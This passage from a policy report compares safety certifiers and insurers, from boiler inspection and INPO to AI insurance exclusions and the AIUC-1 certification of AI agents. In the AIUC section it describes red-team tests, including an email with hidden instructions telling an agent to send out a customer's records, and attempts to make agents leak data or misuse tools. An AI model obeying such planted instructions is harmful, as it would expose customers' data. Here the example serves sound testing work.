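Some of INPO's advantages may be weakening. New companies are developing small reactors, and Place told Gallier that INPO had barely spoken to some of them. Many have investors and designs to protect and won't talk without confidentiality agreements, which INPO is drawing up. Place wants them to understand that a serious event at any plant, including theirs, would cause trouble for the whole industry.

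### Offshore drilling tries to copy INPO

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused an enormous oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP had hired the rig, but the government suspended deepwater drilling for every company, which showed that one oil company's accident could hurt all the others, as in nuclear power.

President Obama's commission on the disaster published its report, *Deep Water*, in January 2011. It urged the industry to create a safety institute modelled on INPO, to work alongside a stronger government regulator. The commission recognised that oil companies competed more and used more varied technology than nuclear operators. It also wanted the institute kept separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote many of the industry's technical standards but was also its main lobbyist.

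The companies founded the Center for Offshore Safety that year within the American Petroleum Institute, which promised to keep it separate from lobbying. The centre collects incident reports, publishes the combined results and spreads good practice. It also accredits the firms that audit offshore operators' safety management systems. Federal rules require those systems and, since 2013, have also required accredited auditors, which gives the centre's accreditation some regulatory force.

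However, the operator still hires and pays the audit firm, and the audit concentrates on the management system, as in Responsible Care. A careful driller also does not have to pay for a careless one's spill, whereas a nuclear operator would have to pay towards another operator's meltdown. The driller therefore has less reason to demand that the centre find out which of its competitors is running a dangerous rig.

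## What separated credible certifiers from captured ones

When the oil companies copied INPO, they left out several of its features. How much those omissions matter depends on which features made the earlier bodies credible.

| Body | Who paid | Who bore the loss from a bad approval | Sanction | Who could be hurt | How failures came to light | What the state required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
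| Manchester association, 1870s | Boiler owners | The association, up to £300 a boiler; injured workers | None beyond advice | Workers and neighbours | Explosions | Nothing until 1882, then reports of explosions |
| Hartford Steam Boiler | Boiler owners, through premiums | The insurer, up to the policy limit | Refusing or cancelling cover | Workers and neighbours | Explosions, as at Brockton | Varied by state |
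| ASME's boiler committees, 1971 | Volunteers gave their time | Hydrolevel, until a court made ASME pay | Withholding the stamp | Boiler users and rival manufacturers | A former customer had a copy of the letter | Compliance with the code in most states |
| UL after 1917 | Manufacturers | Householders and their insurers | Removing the label | Householders | A manufacturer's new owner disclosed deceptive tests | Tested products under many local codes |
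| German boiler associations | Boiler owners, through dues | Owners and injured workers | A member who left got a state inspector | Workers | Explosions | Inspection by an association or an official |
| TÜV companies (PIP, Brumadinho) | The client | Patients and workers; the certifier only if a court ordered it | Refusing the certificate | Patients; people below the dam | Ruptured implants; a collapsed dam | A certificate |
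| INPO | Member companies | All reactor owners | Low scores, then suspension | People near the plant | Contract engineers told the NRC | A federal licence and insurance |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Member companies | Neighbours | Expulsion, unused by 2000 | Neighbours and workers | Academics compared pollution figures | Reports of toxic releases |

In each of these cases, the failure became public only because of an accident or an outsider. INPO had at least spotted Peach Bottom's problems itself, but it kept its scores private.

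### Who chooses the judge

Client payment alone does not seem to explain the certification failures in the PIP and Brumadinho cases, since the German boiler associations and INPO were also funded by the companies they inspected. Unlike those companies, Vale could easily hire another certifier. The historical cases cannot show how much client payment and the freedom to switch each mattered, because the clients and technologies differed in so many other ways.

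The best causal evidence comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers working with the state's pollution regulator removed both. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment.

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court introduced a scheme that required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution on three visits a year and reported to the regulator. To guard against conflicts of interest, the scheme required audit teams to requalify every two years, barred firms from auditing a plant for more than three years running, and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000,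 so the fees were too low for many auditors to have been taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers chose the auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees an audit from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

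Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke. They put 73 per cent of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where a reading would attract little attention. When the colleges repeated the measurements, 59 per cent of readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit, and the new rules cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement can't be explained simply by the choice of more honest auditors.

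The plants also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten.

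The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that each needed the others. If nobody repeats the readings, a plant can bribe the auditor. If the plant still picks the auditor, an auditor known for leniency gets more work. If the fee does not cover the cost of sampling, even an auditor chosen at random has a reason to invent readings.

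The accuracy bonus alone was probably not enough to keep auditors honest. Travelling to the plant and analysing the samples cost about 26,000 rupees more than inventing the figures, while the best-paid auditors earned only 17,500 more than the worst-paid. Presumably auditors also worried about losing future work or their licence. Under the old system they had little reason to fear losing their licence, because hardly anyone checked the reports.

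The experiment ran in one state with money the researchers raised, so a permanent scheme elsewhere might work less well. It would also need someone to pay into the pool.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies worked under a system similar to Gujarat's old one. These agencies grade bonds by how likely investors are to be repaid, and many countries' financial rules rely on the grades. The company issuing a bond usually chose and paid the agency, so it could shop around for a good grade.

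Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of the effect. Griffin and Tang studied one credit rating agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities made by pooling debts and dividing up the payments. The team that monitored existing ratings judged these securities more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Neither study was an experiment, but both fit the pattern in Gujarat.

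In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to charge for ratings up front, much as UL had long charged manufacturers whether or not their products passed. But a client who pays up front can still go elsewhere next time.

### Money at stake

A certifier that loses money when it makes mistakes should be harder for the companies it certifies to sway. But in the essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the American law professor Weil (2026) argues that bearing risk is necessary for good verification but not sufficient.

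The Hydrolevel case supports the view that financial liability for accidents does not guarantee a certifier's impartiality. Hartford Steam Boiler paid when boilers it insured exploded, but one of its executives still helped a manufacturer against a rival.

Insurers may also fail to investigate the risks they cover. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how insurers covered companies against hacking for more than two decades without learning much about their clients' defences. They relied on long questionnaires, partly because brokers and clients disliked anything more intrusive and could take their business to a competitor. They could not measure the risk well, so they set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry. As a result, a company that improved its security often saved nothing on its insurance. In 2019 and 2020,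 a wave of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment, surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many premiums.

Henry Hiller's boiler insurance company had faced the same pressure from clients in 1870. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, argues that cyber insurers have since improved. Many now scan their clients' systems continuously and require measures such as a second proof of identity at login. The two accounts are compatible, since an insurer can learn to inspect properly after heavy losses, but by then the harm has happened.

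A certifier may not need to bear risk at all. UL kept its reputation for a century after the fire insurers stopped funding it, although the insurers kept seats on its councils for some time.

Weil explains this by arguing that the people who buy an electrical product are usually the ones it might hurt, so they want safe products, and manufacturers therefore want rigorous tests. The history fits this explanation rather poorly. Householders bought electric irons in large numbers for fourteen years before UL listed one, and a century later consumers bought hoverboards that no laboratory had certified. An electrician or builder usually chooses a circuit breaker, and the family living with it may never look at the label. Patients had strong reasons to want safe breast implants, but that did not lead anyone to test PIP's gel.

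The economic models that Trout reviews suggest that the less customers can tell about a product's safety, the further manufacturers' precautions tend to fall below the best level for society. Demand for UL's label came mostly from fire insurers, city inspectors and large retailers, who knew what it meant and could refuse goods without it. Retailers may have insisted on it partly because injured customers complain and sue, so customers probably had some indirect influence.

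Insurers gave UL its start, but they funded it directly for little more than twenty years. The number of labels it issued grew twelvefold between 1915 and 1923, mostly after that funding had ended. This counts against Weil's view that UL earned its authority while it answered to the insurers.

### The car insurers' crash tests

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety is a clearer example of insurers paying for honest tests. This American non-profit crashes new cars and publishes ratings of how well they protect people. Car insurers fund it entirely, and manufacturers do not choose who tests their cars. In an article for the Cato Institute, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue write that the insurers' ratings appeared long before the government's and are often stricter. For instance, they cover the strength of a car's roof as well as its tendency to roll over.

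The insurers have good reason to want accurate ratings, because they pay for damaged cars and injured people whichever company built the car. Unlike the manufacturers' employees who sat on ASME's boiler committees, they gain nothing by favouring one manufacturer. They also share the cost of the tests, as the fire insurers did with Merrill's laboratory.

The institute cannot ban a car, so it relies on buyers to act on its ratings. Weil's argument about customers therefore fits the institute better than it fits UL. Drivers can compare two models before choosing, and they have a reason to, because they would be in the crash. This gives a manufacturer with a mediocre rating a reason to improve its car even if the car is legal.

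The number of lives the ratings have saved is uncertain. Trout says that they and the insurers' campaign for airbags contributed to a 90 per cent fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. But the ratings began only around 1960, according to Ben-Shahar and Logue, and better roads and medicine also saved lives. A 2022 study by Matthew Brumbelow, cited in Trout's earlier article, found that the institute's headlight ratings correlate with crash rates at night. This evidence is more specific, though careful drivers may also be more likely to choose cars with better headlights.

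The arrangement depends on the product being easy to obtain. Anyone with enough money can buy a car and crash-test it, but nobody could inspect the inside of a Lancashire mill owner's boiler without his permission, and an outside engineer could not have drilled into Vale's dam.

### Can insurers act as regulators?

The crash tests are one example in a wider argument about whether insurance makes people safer. Ben-Shahar and Logue's *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) bases its case for insurers on information and incentives. An insurer that misjudges a risk loses money, while a government official who writes a bad safety rule usually loses nothing. An insurer can also offer a discount and let each customer decide whether a precaution is worth its cost, whereas a regulator typically has to require it of everyone or no one.

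Insurers can also encourage precautions that protect other people. Ben-Shahar and Logue give the example of LoJack, a transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. It also deters thieves from stealing other cars, but an owner has little reason to consider that benefit when deciding whether to buy one. An insurer that covers many of those cars benefits from fewer thefts, and insurers often took 20 per cent off the premium for owners who installed LoJack.

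Even these two supporters do not think the argument works everywhere. A health insurer seldom knows whether a customer owns a dangerous ladder, so it can do little about ladder accidents. The ladder manufacturer's liability insurer can do much more, because it can ask how the company designs and inspects its products.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, think supporters exaggerate what insurers achieve. In their view, most of what insurers call loss prevention only undoes part of the moral hazard that insurance creates. Suppose a company would cause $100 million of expected harm a year without insurance, but $120 million with it because it takes less care. If the insurer's inspections then prevent $15 million of harm, the insurer can truthfully advertise that reduction, but the public is still $5 million worse off than if the company had no insurance.

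Insurers can also cut their own costs without making anyone safer. Schwarcz and Wolff report that after a cyberattack, the lawyers insurers provide sometimes do not want investigators to record which defences were missing, in case a court later sees the record. Omitting this information reduces the client's liability but makes the next attack harder to prevent.

In *The Dark Side of Insurance*, Avraham and Porat accept that each insurer wants its own customers to have fewer accidents in the short term, but they argue that insurers as a group need the world to stay risky, because otherwise nobody would buy insurance. The history of boiler insurance gives this argument only limited support. British insurers lobbied against government inspection in 1869, which protected their market. But American insurers spent more of their premiums on inspecting boilers than on paying claims, which is hard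 to reconcile with wanting boilers to stay dangerous.

Trout tries to settle the argument by working out when the gain from insurance outweighs the carelessness it encourages. Trout works for an AI insurer and so has an interest in the answer, though the article says the company did not pay for the research.

According to Trout, insurers can improve on a company's own level of care only if something has distorted it. A company that would pay in full for any harm, and that judged its risks correctly, would already take the right precautions. Insurers have more to correct when a company could not pay for a disaster, when its founders are overconfident, or when competitors would share the benefit of its safety research. They have less to correct when the victims are the company's own customers, who can sometimes punish an unsafe product by not buying it.

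Whether insurers correct the problem depends on the kind of insurance. Trout expects the best results from specialist and mutual insurers that cover a few large clients against large losses, under laws that make clear who must pay. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of an insurer's attention. Small policies for many different customers are not worth much individual inspection, and vague liability rules make it tempting to spend money on lawyers.

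The studies Trout cites have mixed results, roughly as this theory predicts. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to increase it, while insurance against large spills and leaking storage tanks seems to reduce harm. Researchers have found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful. But in one study, drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them became 30 per cent safer, though they were already safer than average.

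Hartford Steam Boiler fits part of the theory. It specialised in one kind of machine and could see most of what it insured, but it had shareholders and many of its customers were small. Under the theory, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited should have done even better, since it is a specialised mutual with a few large members, but there is no sign that it put pressure on Peach Bottom before the regulator closed the plant.

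### Power and second opinions

Many of the safety bodies lacked a strong sanction, but having power also makes a certifier worth capturing. Because customers trusted ASME and its code, a private letter about fuel cutoffs was valuable to McDonnell & Miller. Before 2005, chemical companies had little reason to manipulate Responsible Care, because it denied its members almost nothing.

Giving a certifier a monopoly does not solve this problem. It removes the temptation to win clients by being lenient, which helped UL in its early decades and still helps INPO. But ASME had no real rival either, so Hydrolevel had no other certifier to turn to when the committee's chairman misread the code.

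An outside second opinion can protect against both leniency and unfair strictness in a certifier. The Economy fuse company got one from the Bureau of Standards, and engineering colleges provided a similar check in Gujarat.

But a second observer is useful only if somebody acts on what it finds. The Consumer Product Safety Commission confirmed that some Federal Pacific circuit breakers failed UL's test but ordered no recall. The second observer can also miss the problem, as the NRC did at Davis-Besse.

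No single feature in the table separates the credible bodies from the others. The better ones mostly operated where a client could not easily replace an evaluator it disliked, and where someone with the power to punish the client might learn what the evaluator had found. That was the NRC in INPO's case and the pollution regulator in Gujarat. Only the Gujarat study tested such an arrangement by experiment.

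### Did certification help technologies spread?

Supporters of insurance often claim that it makes dangerous technologies possible as well as safer. CSIS writes that for many American businesses, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited.

British steam power is a strong counterexample to the idea that a technology needs a trusted certifier to spread, since it grew while most boilers had no independent inspector. No law required factory owners to insure their boilers, and they had little liability to insure against. Steam might have spread even faster with better inspection, particularly among cautious owners.

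The evidence from electricity is somewhat better. William Merrill's inspections helped persuade fire insurers to cover the Chicago world's fair, which helped a large electrical installation go ahead. But it was one event, the account comes from UL's own history, and the organisers might have found other insurance or rewired the buildings.

UL's label later made it easier for city inspectors to approve equipment they could not test, which may have sped up electrification. The electric iron, however, spread quickly without the label. A convincing test would compare how quickly homes got electricity in cities that adopted electrical codes early and in similar cities that adopted them late. UL's histories include no such comparison.

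Insurance seems to matter most when lenders or the law require it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many of them limited cover for terrorism or stopped selling it. Trout writes that major building projects and commercial aviation stopped, because banks often require such cover before they will lend, until the government provided subsidised insurance and reinsurance. The sudden loss of cover makes this a useful test, but the attacks also frightened passengers and investors, so the missing insurance cannot explain the whole effect.

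It also shows that having someone to pay for losses has a value distinct from that of inspection. Similarly, no insurer would cover the first commercial nuclear plants until the government intervened, more than twenty years before the industry founded INPO.

Certifiers can also hold a technology back, as ASME did with Hydrolevel's fuel cutoff and, if the Justice Department's allegations were right, with foreign boilers. Such rules may reassure buyers about a technology in general while making a better version harder to sell.

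All these comparisons rely on organisations whose histories someone had a reason to record. Hartford Steam Boiler, UL and TÜV SÜD lasted long enough to publish their own, while Fitch's paper contains little more than a remark about the erratic career of Hartford's first American competitor. If ten strict inspection companies and ten lax ones had opened in 1860, and explosions had bankrupted eight of the lax ones by 1900, a historian studying the twelve survivors would find ten strict companies and might conclude that private inspectors are usually strict. If customers had instead deserted the strict companies, most survivors would be lax and the historian might conclude the opposite.

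The failures are a selected group too. Hydrolevel, PIP and Brumadinho left extensive court records, but a certifier that passed bad work and happened to avoid an accident left nothing to study. The Gujarat experiment largely avoids this problem because it included every plant the researchers found eligible in two regions, whether or not anything had gone wrong there.

It is harder to find inventions that failed to spread because nobody would insure them or vouch for their safety. Steam and electricity succeeded, so we cannot use them to estimate how often this happened.

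## AI insurance and product certification today

AI may show what happens when insurers refuse to cover a technology that businesses already use. Until recently, most insurers neither charged for AI risks nor excluded them. A general liability policy, which pays when a company injures someone or damages their property, would usually pay whether or not software had contributed to the accident. Lawyers call this arrangement "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

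### Permission to exclude

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove cover for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of them. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to a company's products and finished work.

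The broadest clause applies to any harm "arising out of" generative AI, so the insurer needs to show only a connection between the harm and the AI. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) gives an example from a law firm and a company that sells AI tools for investigating workplace accidents. If an employer uses such a tool and its output contributes to a worker's injury, the insurer may refuse to pay. The insurer W.R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion, for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that Berkley could refuse a claim merely because the injured person had alleged that AI was involved.

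CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. State insurance commissioners had approved over 80 per cent of such requests by April, according to the news site The Information, which CSIS cites. By mid-year, 2,369 exclusion records were in force across 49 states.

These figures count permissions, and an insurer with permission may not use it. AIG, for example, told regulators that claims from generative AI would probably increase, but says it has no current plans to apply its exclusion. The lawyer Alana McMullin told Jergler that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the clauses until policies came up for renewal. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers still do not mention AI. The withdrawal that CSIS describes is therefore mostly preparation to withdraw.

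CSIS also illustrates the retreat with a table that compares 14 kinds of AI harm with eight kinds of business insurance. Cover is available for only 13 of the 112 combinations and limited for another 9. But the table is adapted from work that the insurance broker Aon published in 2023, well before ISO's clauses took effect, so it cannot show that insurers have retreated since then. Many of the gaps also have little to do with AI. For example, employment insurance is not meant to cover patent disputes.

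If insurers start to use the exclusions, businesses may struggle to replace the cover. Rosanes (2026) reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that no "admitted" product, meaning one sold under state insurance rules, fills the gap for contractors. John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

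### The Berliner test

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in 1982. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied them to generative AI in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, written for the Geneva Association, a think tank of insurance company chief executives.

| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
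| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | An untested system may make the same mistake again and again |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case it can afford | One bad model can disrupt many businesses at once |
| Average loss | Claims of moderate size | Fines and damaged reputations can be very expensive |
| Loss frequency | Enough similar claims to estimate a rate | There are few past claims, and uses vary widely |
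| Information asymmetry | A client that knows little more than the insurer does | Insurers struggle to verify what clients run and how they control it |
| Adequate premiums | A price that covers losses and that clients can pay | Uncertainty raises the price, especially for small firms |
| Acceptable limits | Enough cover to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer large amounts |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Some AI output is harmful or biased |
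| Legality | Clear and stable law | Courts and legislators are still settling copyright and liability |

CSIS's paper gives two conflicting versions of the result. Its list of key judgments names maximum possible loss, loss frequency and information asymmetry as outright failures and puts the other six criteria at risk. The main text lists average loss instead of loss frequency among the failures, and describes five criteria as under strain and one as presenting little difficulty. The Geneva Association's own summary supports the main text, since it singles out maximum loss, average loss and information asymmetry.

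Jia and colleagues call their ratings "inherently subjective", and the case for rating AI as failing the average-loss test is open to question. CSIS supports it with four examples, from C$812 for bad advice by Air Canada's chatbot to a $1.5 billion settlement by the AI developer Anthropic. It attributes all four to systems that confidently generate false content. But Anthropic's settlement was about copyright, and in another example criminals used a fake video to steal $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. Insurers could price these risks separately, as they already do with fire and theft.

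The problem of maximum loss is harder to avoid. Suppose an insurer sells $10 million of cover to each of 1,000 businesses, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a total loss in a year. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will very rarely pay more than $200 million. But if every business uses the same AI model and all the losses come from faults in that model, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The expected loss is the same, but only an enormous insurer could survive the bad year. The example is extreme, but Trout and colleagues report that three companies' models account for over 80 per cent of business deployments.

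Boiler insurers dealt with information asymmetry by sending inspectors inside the boilers, but AI insurers mostly have no equivalent. A 2025 survey of the Lloyd's insurance market in London, quoted by CSIS, found that insurers collected little data on how clients used AI. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed thought their clients managed AI risks adequately, while in another survey only one business in five had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups and different questions, so the gap between their results may be smaller than it looks.

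### Policies that name AI

Some insurers have begun to sell cover that explicitly includes AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re, which has owned Hartford Steam Boiler since 2009, offers one of the closest parallels to boiler insurance. Its experts examine an AI system before the company insures it, and the price depends on the system's error rate. The policy can pay for the client's own losses when the system fails, without anyone having to sue. In a simplified example, a bank's mortgage-screening tool might be expected to wrongly approve no more than 100 loans in 10,000. If it wrongly approved 180, the policy might pay for losses on the extra 80. Munich Re already insures a tool of this kind.

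| Insurer or agency | What it offers |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | Payment for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected |
| Armilla | Legal costs and damages when a model makes errors or invents facts |
| AXA XL | An addition to cyber policies for companies that develop their own generative AI |
| PICC, China | A trial policy for AI output that infringes copyright or harms a reputation |
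| CFC | Explicit AI cover in seven existing kinds of policy |

Armilla is a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies while other insurers, in this case at Lloyd's, pay the claims. Specialist AI policies typically cover at most $25 million to $50 million per client, according to CSIS.

Businesses seem to want more AI insurance. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in six countries, over 90 per cent saw a need for generative AI cover, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent more for it. Jia and colleagues found this willingness to pay surprisingly high and advised caution. The keenest buyers included companies that had already suffered severe AI failures, which may be a sign of adverse selection.

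### AIUC's standard for AI agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, is the closest modern copy of the old safety bodies. Like Underwriters Laboratories, it writes a standard and tests products against it, and like Hartford Steam Boiler, it connects its inspections to insurance. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that it had raised $40 million by September 2026. AIUC is the AI insurer that employs Trout.

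AIUC certifies AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, such as answering customers or changing files. Its standard, AIUC-1, contains more than 50 controls under six headings: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* is the most useful independent account of the standard.

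A software company that wants a certificate first chooses which agent to submit. According to the audit firm Schellman, AIUC helps the company fix any gaps, such as missing policies or technical safeguards. AIUC then attacks the agent with thousands of test scenarios. In a prompt injection test, an email might contain hidden instructions telling the agent to send out a customer's records. AIUC also tries to make the agent invent facts, leak data or misuse its tools. A separate audit firm reviews the company's procedures and evidence. The audit firm Sensiba says this material includes the agent's code, settings and activity logs. The process takes four to ten weeks, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*.

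The company needs a new audit every year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every three months. Hartford Steam Boiler inspected its boilers about as often, but boilers changed slowly, while a software company can replace the model inside an agent in an afternoon. Zeltser therefore advises buyers to check which agent, tools and model version the audit covered, and to ask for the results of the latest quarterly test. Some of the safety and society controls require judgment, and a company may be able to satisfy them with documents alone.

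AIUC's tests examine the product itself, unlike TÜV Rheinland's audit of PIP, but even a large number of tests leaves considerable room for failure. If an agent passed all of 5,000 tests drawn at random from its normal work, we could be 95 per cent confident that it failed less than about 0.06 per cent of the time. An agent that handles a million conversations a month could still fail up to about 600 times. AIUC's scenarios are deliberately hostile, so the agent may do better in ordinary conversations. But the scenarios are based on past incidents and may miss new kinds of failure.

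ElevenLabs, which sells agents that talk to customers, was among the first companies to get insurance this way. It says its agents underwent 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The anonymous wiki page *AIUC-1* also lists the software companies UiPath and Intercom as certified.

None of this shows that certified agents cause fewer losses. An insurer would have to compare claims involving certified agents with claims involving similar uncertified ones, but the standard has existed only since mid-2025. The comparison would also have to account for the possibility that careful companies apply first, as careful mill owners seem to have done in Manchester.

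### What AIUC stands to lose

The certificate gives access to insurance, which AIUC says can cover up to $50 million in losses (Coverager, *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*). The company argues that software companies need insurance to win large customers and must adopt safeguards to get it (Trout, Dattani and Kvist, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*). Trout and colleagues also recommend that insurers use test results when setting premiums, much as boiler insurers might have charged less for a boiler with better plates.

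AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Zeltser cites the critic Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt the company directly, which gives them a reason to be strict.

How much a large claim would hurt AIUC depends on who pays it. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by the security company Mindgard, says AIUC earns commission on policies from a partner insurer, plus a further commission that depends on results, and does not carry the full risk. Suppose AIUC sells $20 million of insurance and earns a basic commission of $3 million, plus $1 million if claims stay low. A $50 million claim would then cost AIUC $1 million and the partner insurer $50 million. AIUC might also lose the partner's business, which could matter more. AIUC would therefore have something at stake, but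 much less than Hartford Steam Boiler had when it paid claims itself. The partner insurer would have a stronger reason than AIUC to check AIUC's work.

The company seeking the certificate chooses its own auditor. Besides Schellman, the certification firm BSI offers AIUC-1 audits, and Sensiba has provisional accreditation, so a company can look for a sympathetic auditor. This matters less than it did at Brumadinho because AIUC runs the technical tests itself. But AIUC also helps applicants fix their agents before testing them, a kind of consulting that Underwriters Laboratories avoided.

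It is unclear whether anyone independent checks the auditors. Zeltser reports that AIUC accredits them itself. According to the wiki, ANAB, an American accreditation board, accredited Schellman in February 2026. Even if the wiki is right, that accreditation would cover the auditor's competence, not the quality of AIUC's standard or tests.

AIUC-1 leaves another gap because it does not define an "AI agent". A company therefore decides what to submit and which tools and data to include, much as the Britannia ironworks chose which boilers Marten's inspectors saw.

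UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles that UL published in 2020, requires the manufacturer to assemble a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe for its intended use. An assessor looks for gaps in the argument, but there is no fixed road test that every vehicle must pass. This suits a machine that may meet situations no tester thought of, though the quality of the review depends heavily on how hard the assessor tries to find fault.

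### Insuring the model's developer

Most of this cover is for businesses that use AI or build products with it. A frontier developer, whose model may run inside thousands of those products, is a much larger risk. According to CSIS, the *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay a copyright settlement five times that size from its own funds. Aon's Kevin Kalinich said insurers did not yet have enough capacity to cover frontier model developers.

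Both companies have reportedly considered a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent company. A captive can set money aside for claims, but it gives no outsider a reason to inspect the model. If the captive passes part of the risk to a reinsurer, the reinsurer might insist on an inspection.

Developers also limit what they owe to customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, although OpenAI and several rivals promise to cover customers against copyright claims. Suppose a business pays OpenAI $200,000 a year and a faulty agent costs it $5 million. The business can recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI, and its general liability insurer may have excluded AI. A specialist policy might not pay either. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers exclude failures by the model's developer for now, because a single fault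 could cause too many claims at once.

An insurer can ask a business that uses an AI agent to restrict what the agent may do or to have a person approve large payments, but it cannot change how the developer trains the model. AIUC-1 certification has a similar limit, because the company that buys the certificate often uses another company's model. Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance, and other reformers want auditors to examine developers directly.

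### The example of cyber insurance

AI insurance is following the path cyber insurance took. Standard policies at first covered some hacking losses without mentioning them, and then insurers added exclusions and sold separate cover. The first cyber policies, in the late 1990s, had narrow terms and very low limits, according to Jia and colleagues.

CSIS partly supports both Schwarcz and Wolff's view that the cyber insurance market did little to improve security and Trout's reply that insurers now demand better safeguards. It says that cyber insurers' demands determined what companies' security looked like in practice, but that the market matured without a way to verify their defences. Both statements could be true if companies learned from insurers' questionnaires which safeguards to claim.

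Trout's reply is persuasive about recent practice, but requiring a safeguard doesn't guarantee that losses fall. A better test would be whether insured companies suffer fewer serious attacks than similar uninsured ones. Even if recent cyber insurance passes that test, AI insurers may find its methods hard to copy. A cyber insurer can check a client's network for weaknesses from outside. Tomo Asaka of the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine, writing in the Geneva Association's report, observes that AI is mostly used inside companies, with little public information available, and that many of its failures come from the product itself rather than from an attacker.

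AI insurers also cannot count on having twenty years to learn from claims. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, an agent could handle tasks eight times as long at the end of a one-year policy as at the start, so last year's claims would be a poor guide to next year's. The researchers want insurers to rely more on direct tests of current systems, and think insurers could offer cover in the billions of dollars by 2030 if they cooperate on data and standards.

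An AI insurer that demands thousands of tests would still have to compete with ordinary policies that cover AI without mentioning it. More than 60 per cent of the medium and large companies in the Geneva Association's survey believed that they already had cover for generative AI. The new exclusions could give those companies a reason to buy from insurers that inspect. They could also lead businesses to use AI without insurance, as most British factory owners once used steam.

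## Paid auditors and licensed verifiers for frontier AI developers

Insurers have little influence over how frontier developers train their models. Several American politicians and policy researchers instead want government-licensed private inspectors to examine those developers. These inspectors are usually called independent verification organisations, or IVOs.

### Regulators that sell their services

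The idea draws heavily on work by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Their *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) proposes that the government set the required outcome and license several private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits. Each AI developer would buy the services of one of them. The private regulator would work out how to achieve the outcome, and the government would check whether it had done so.

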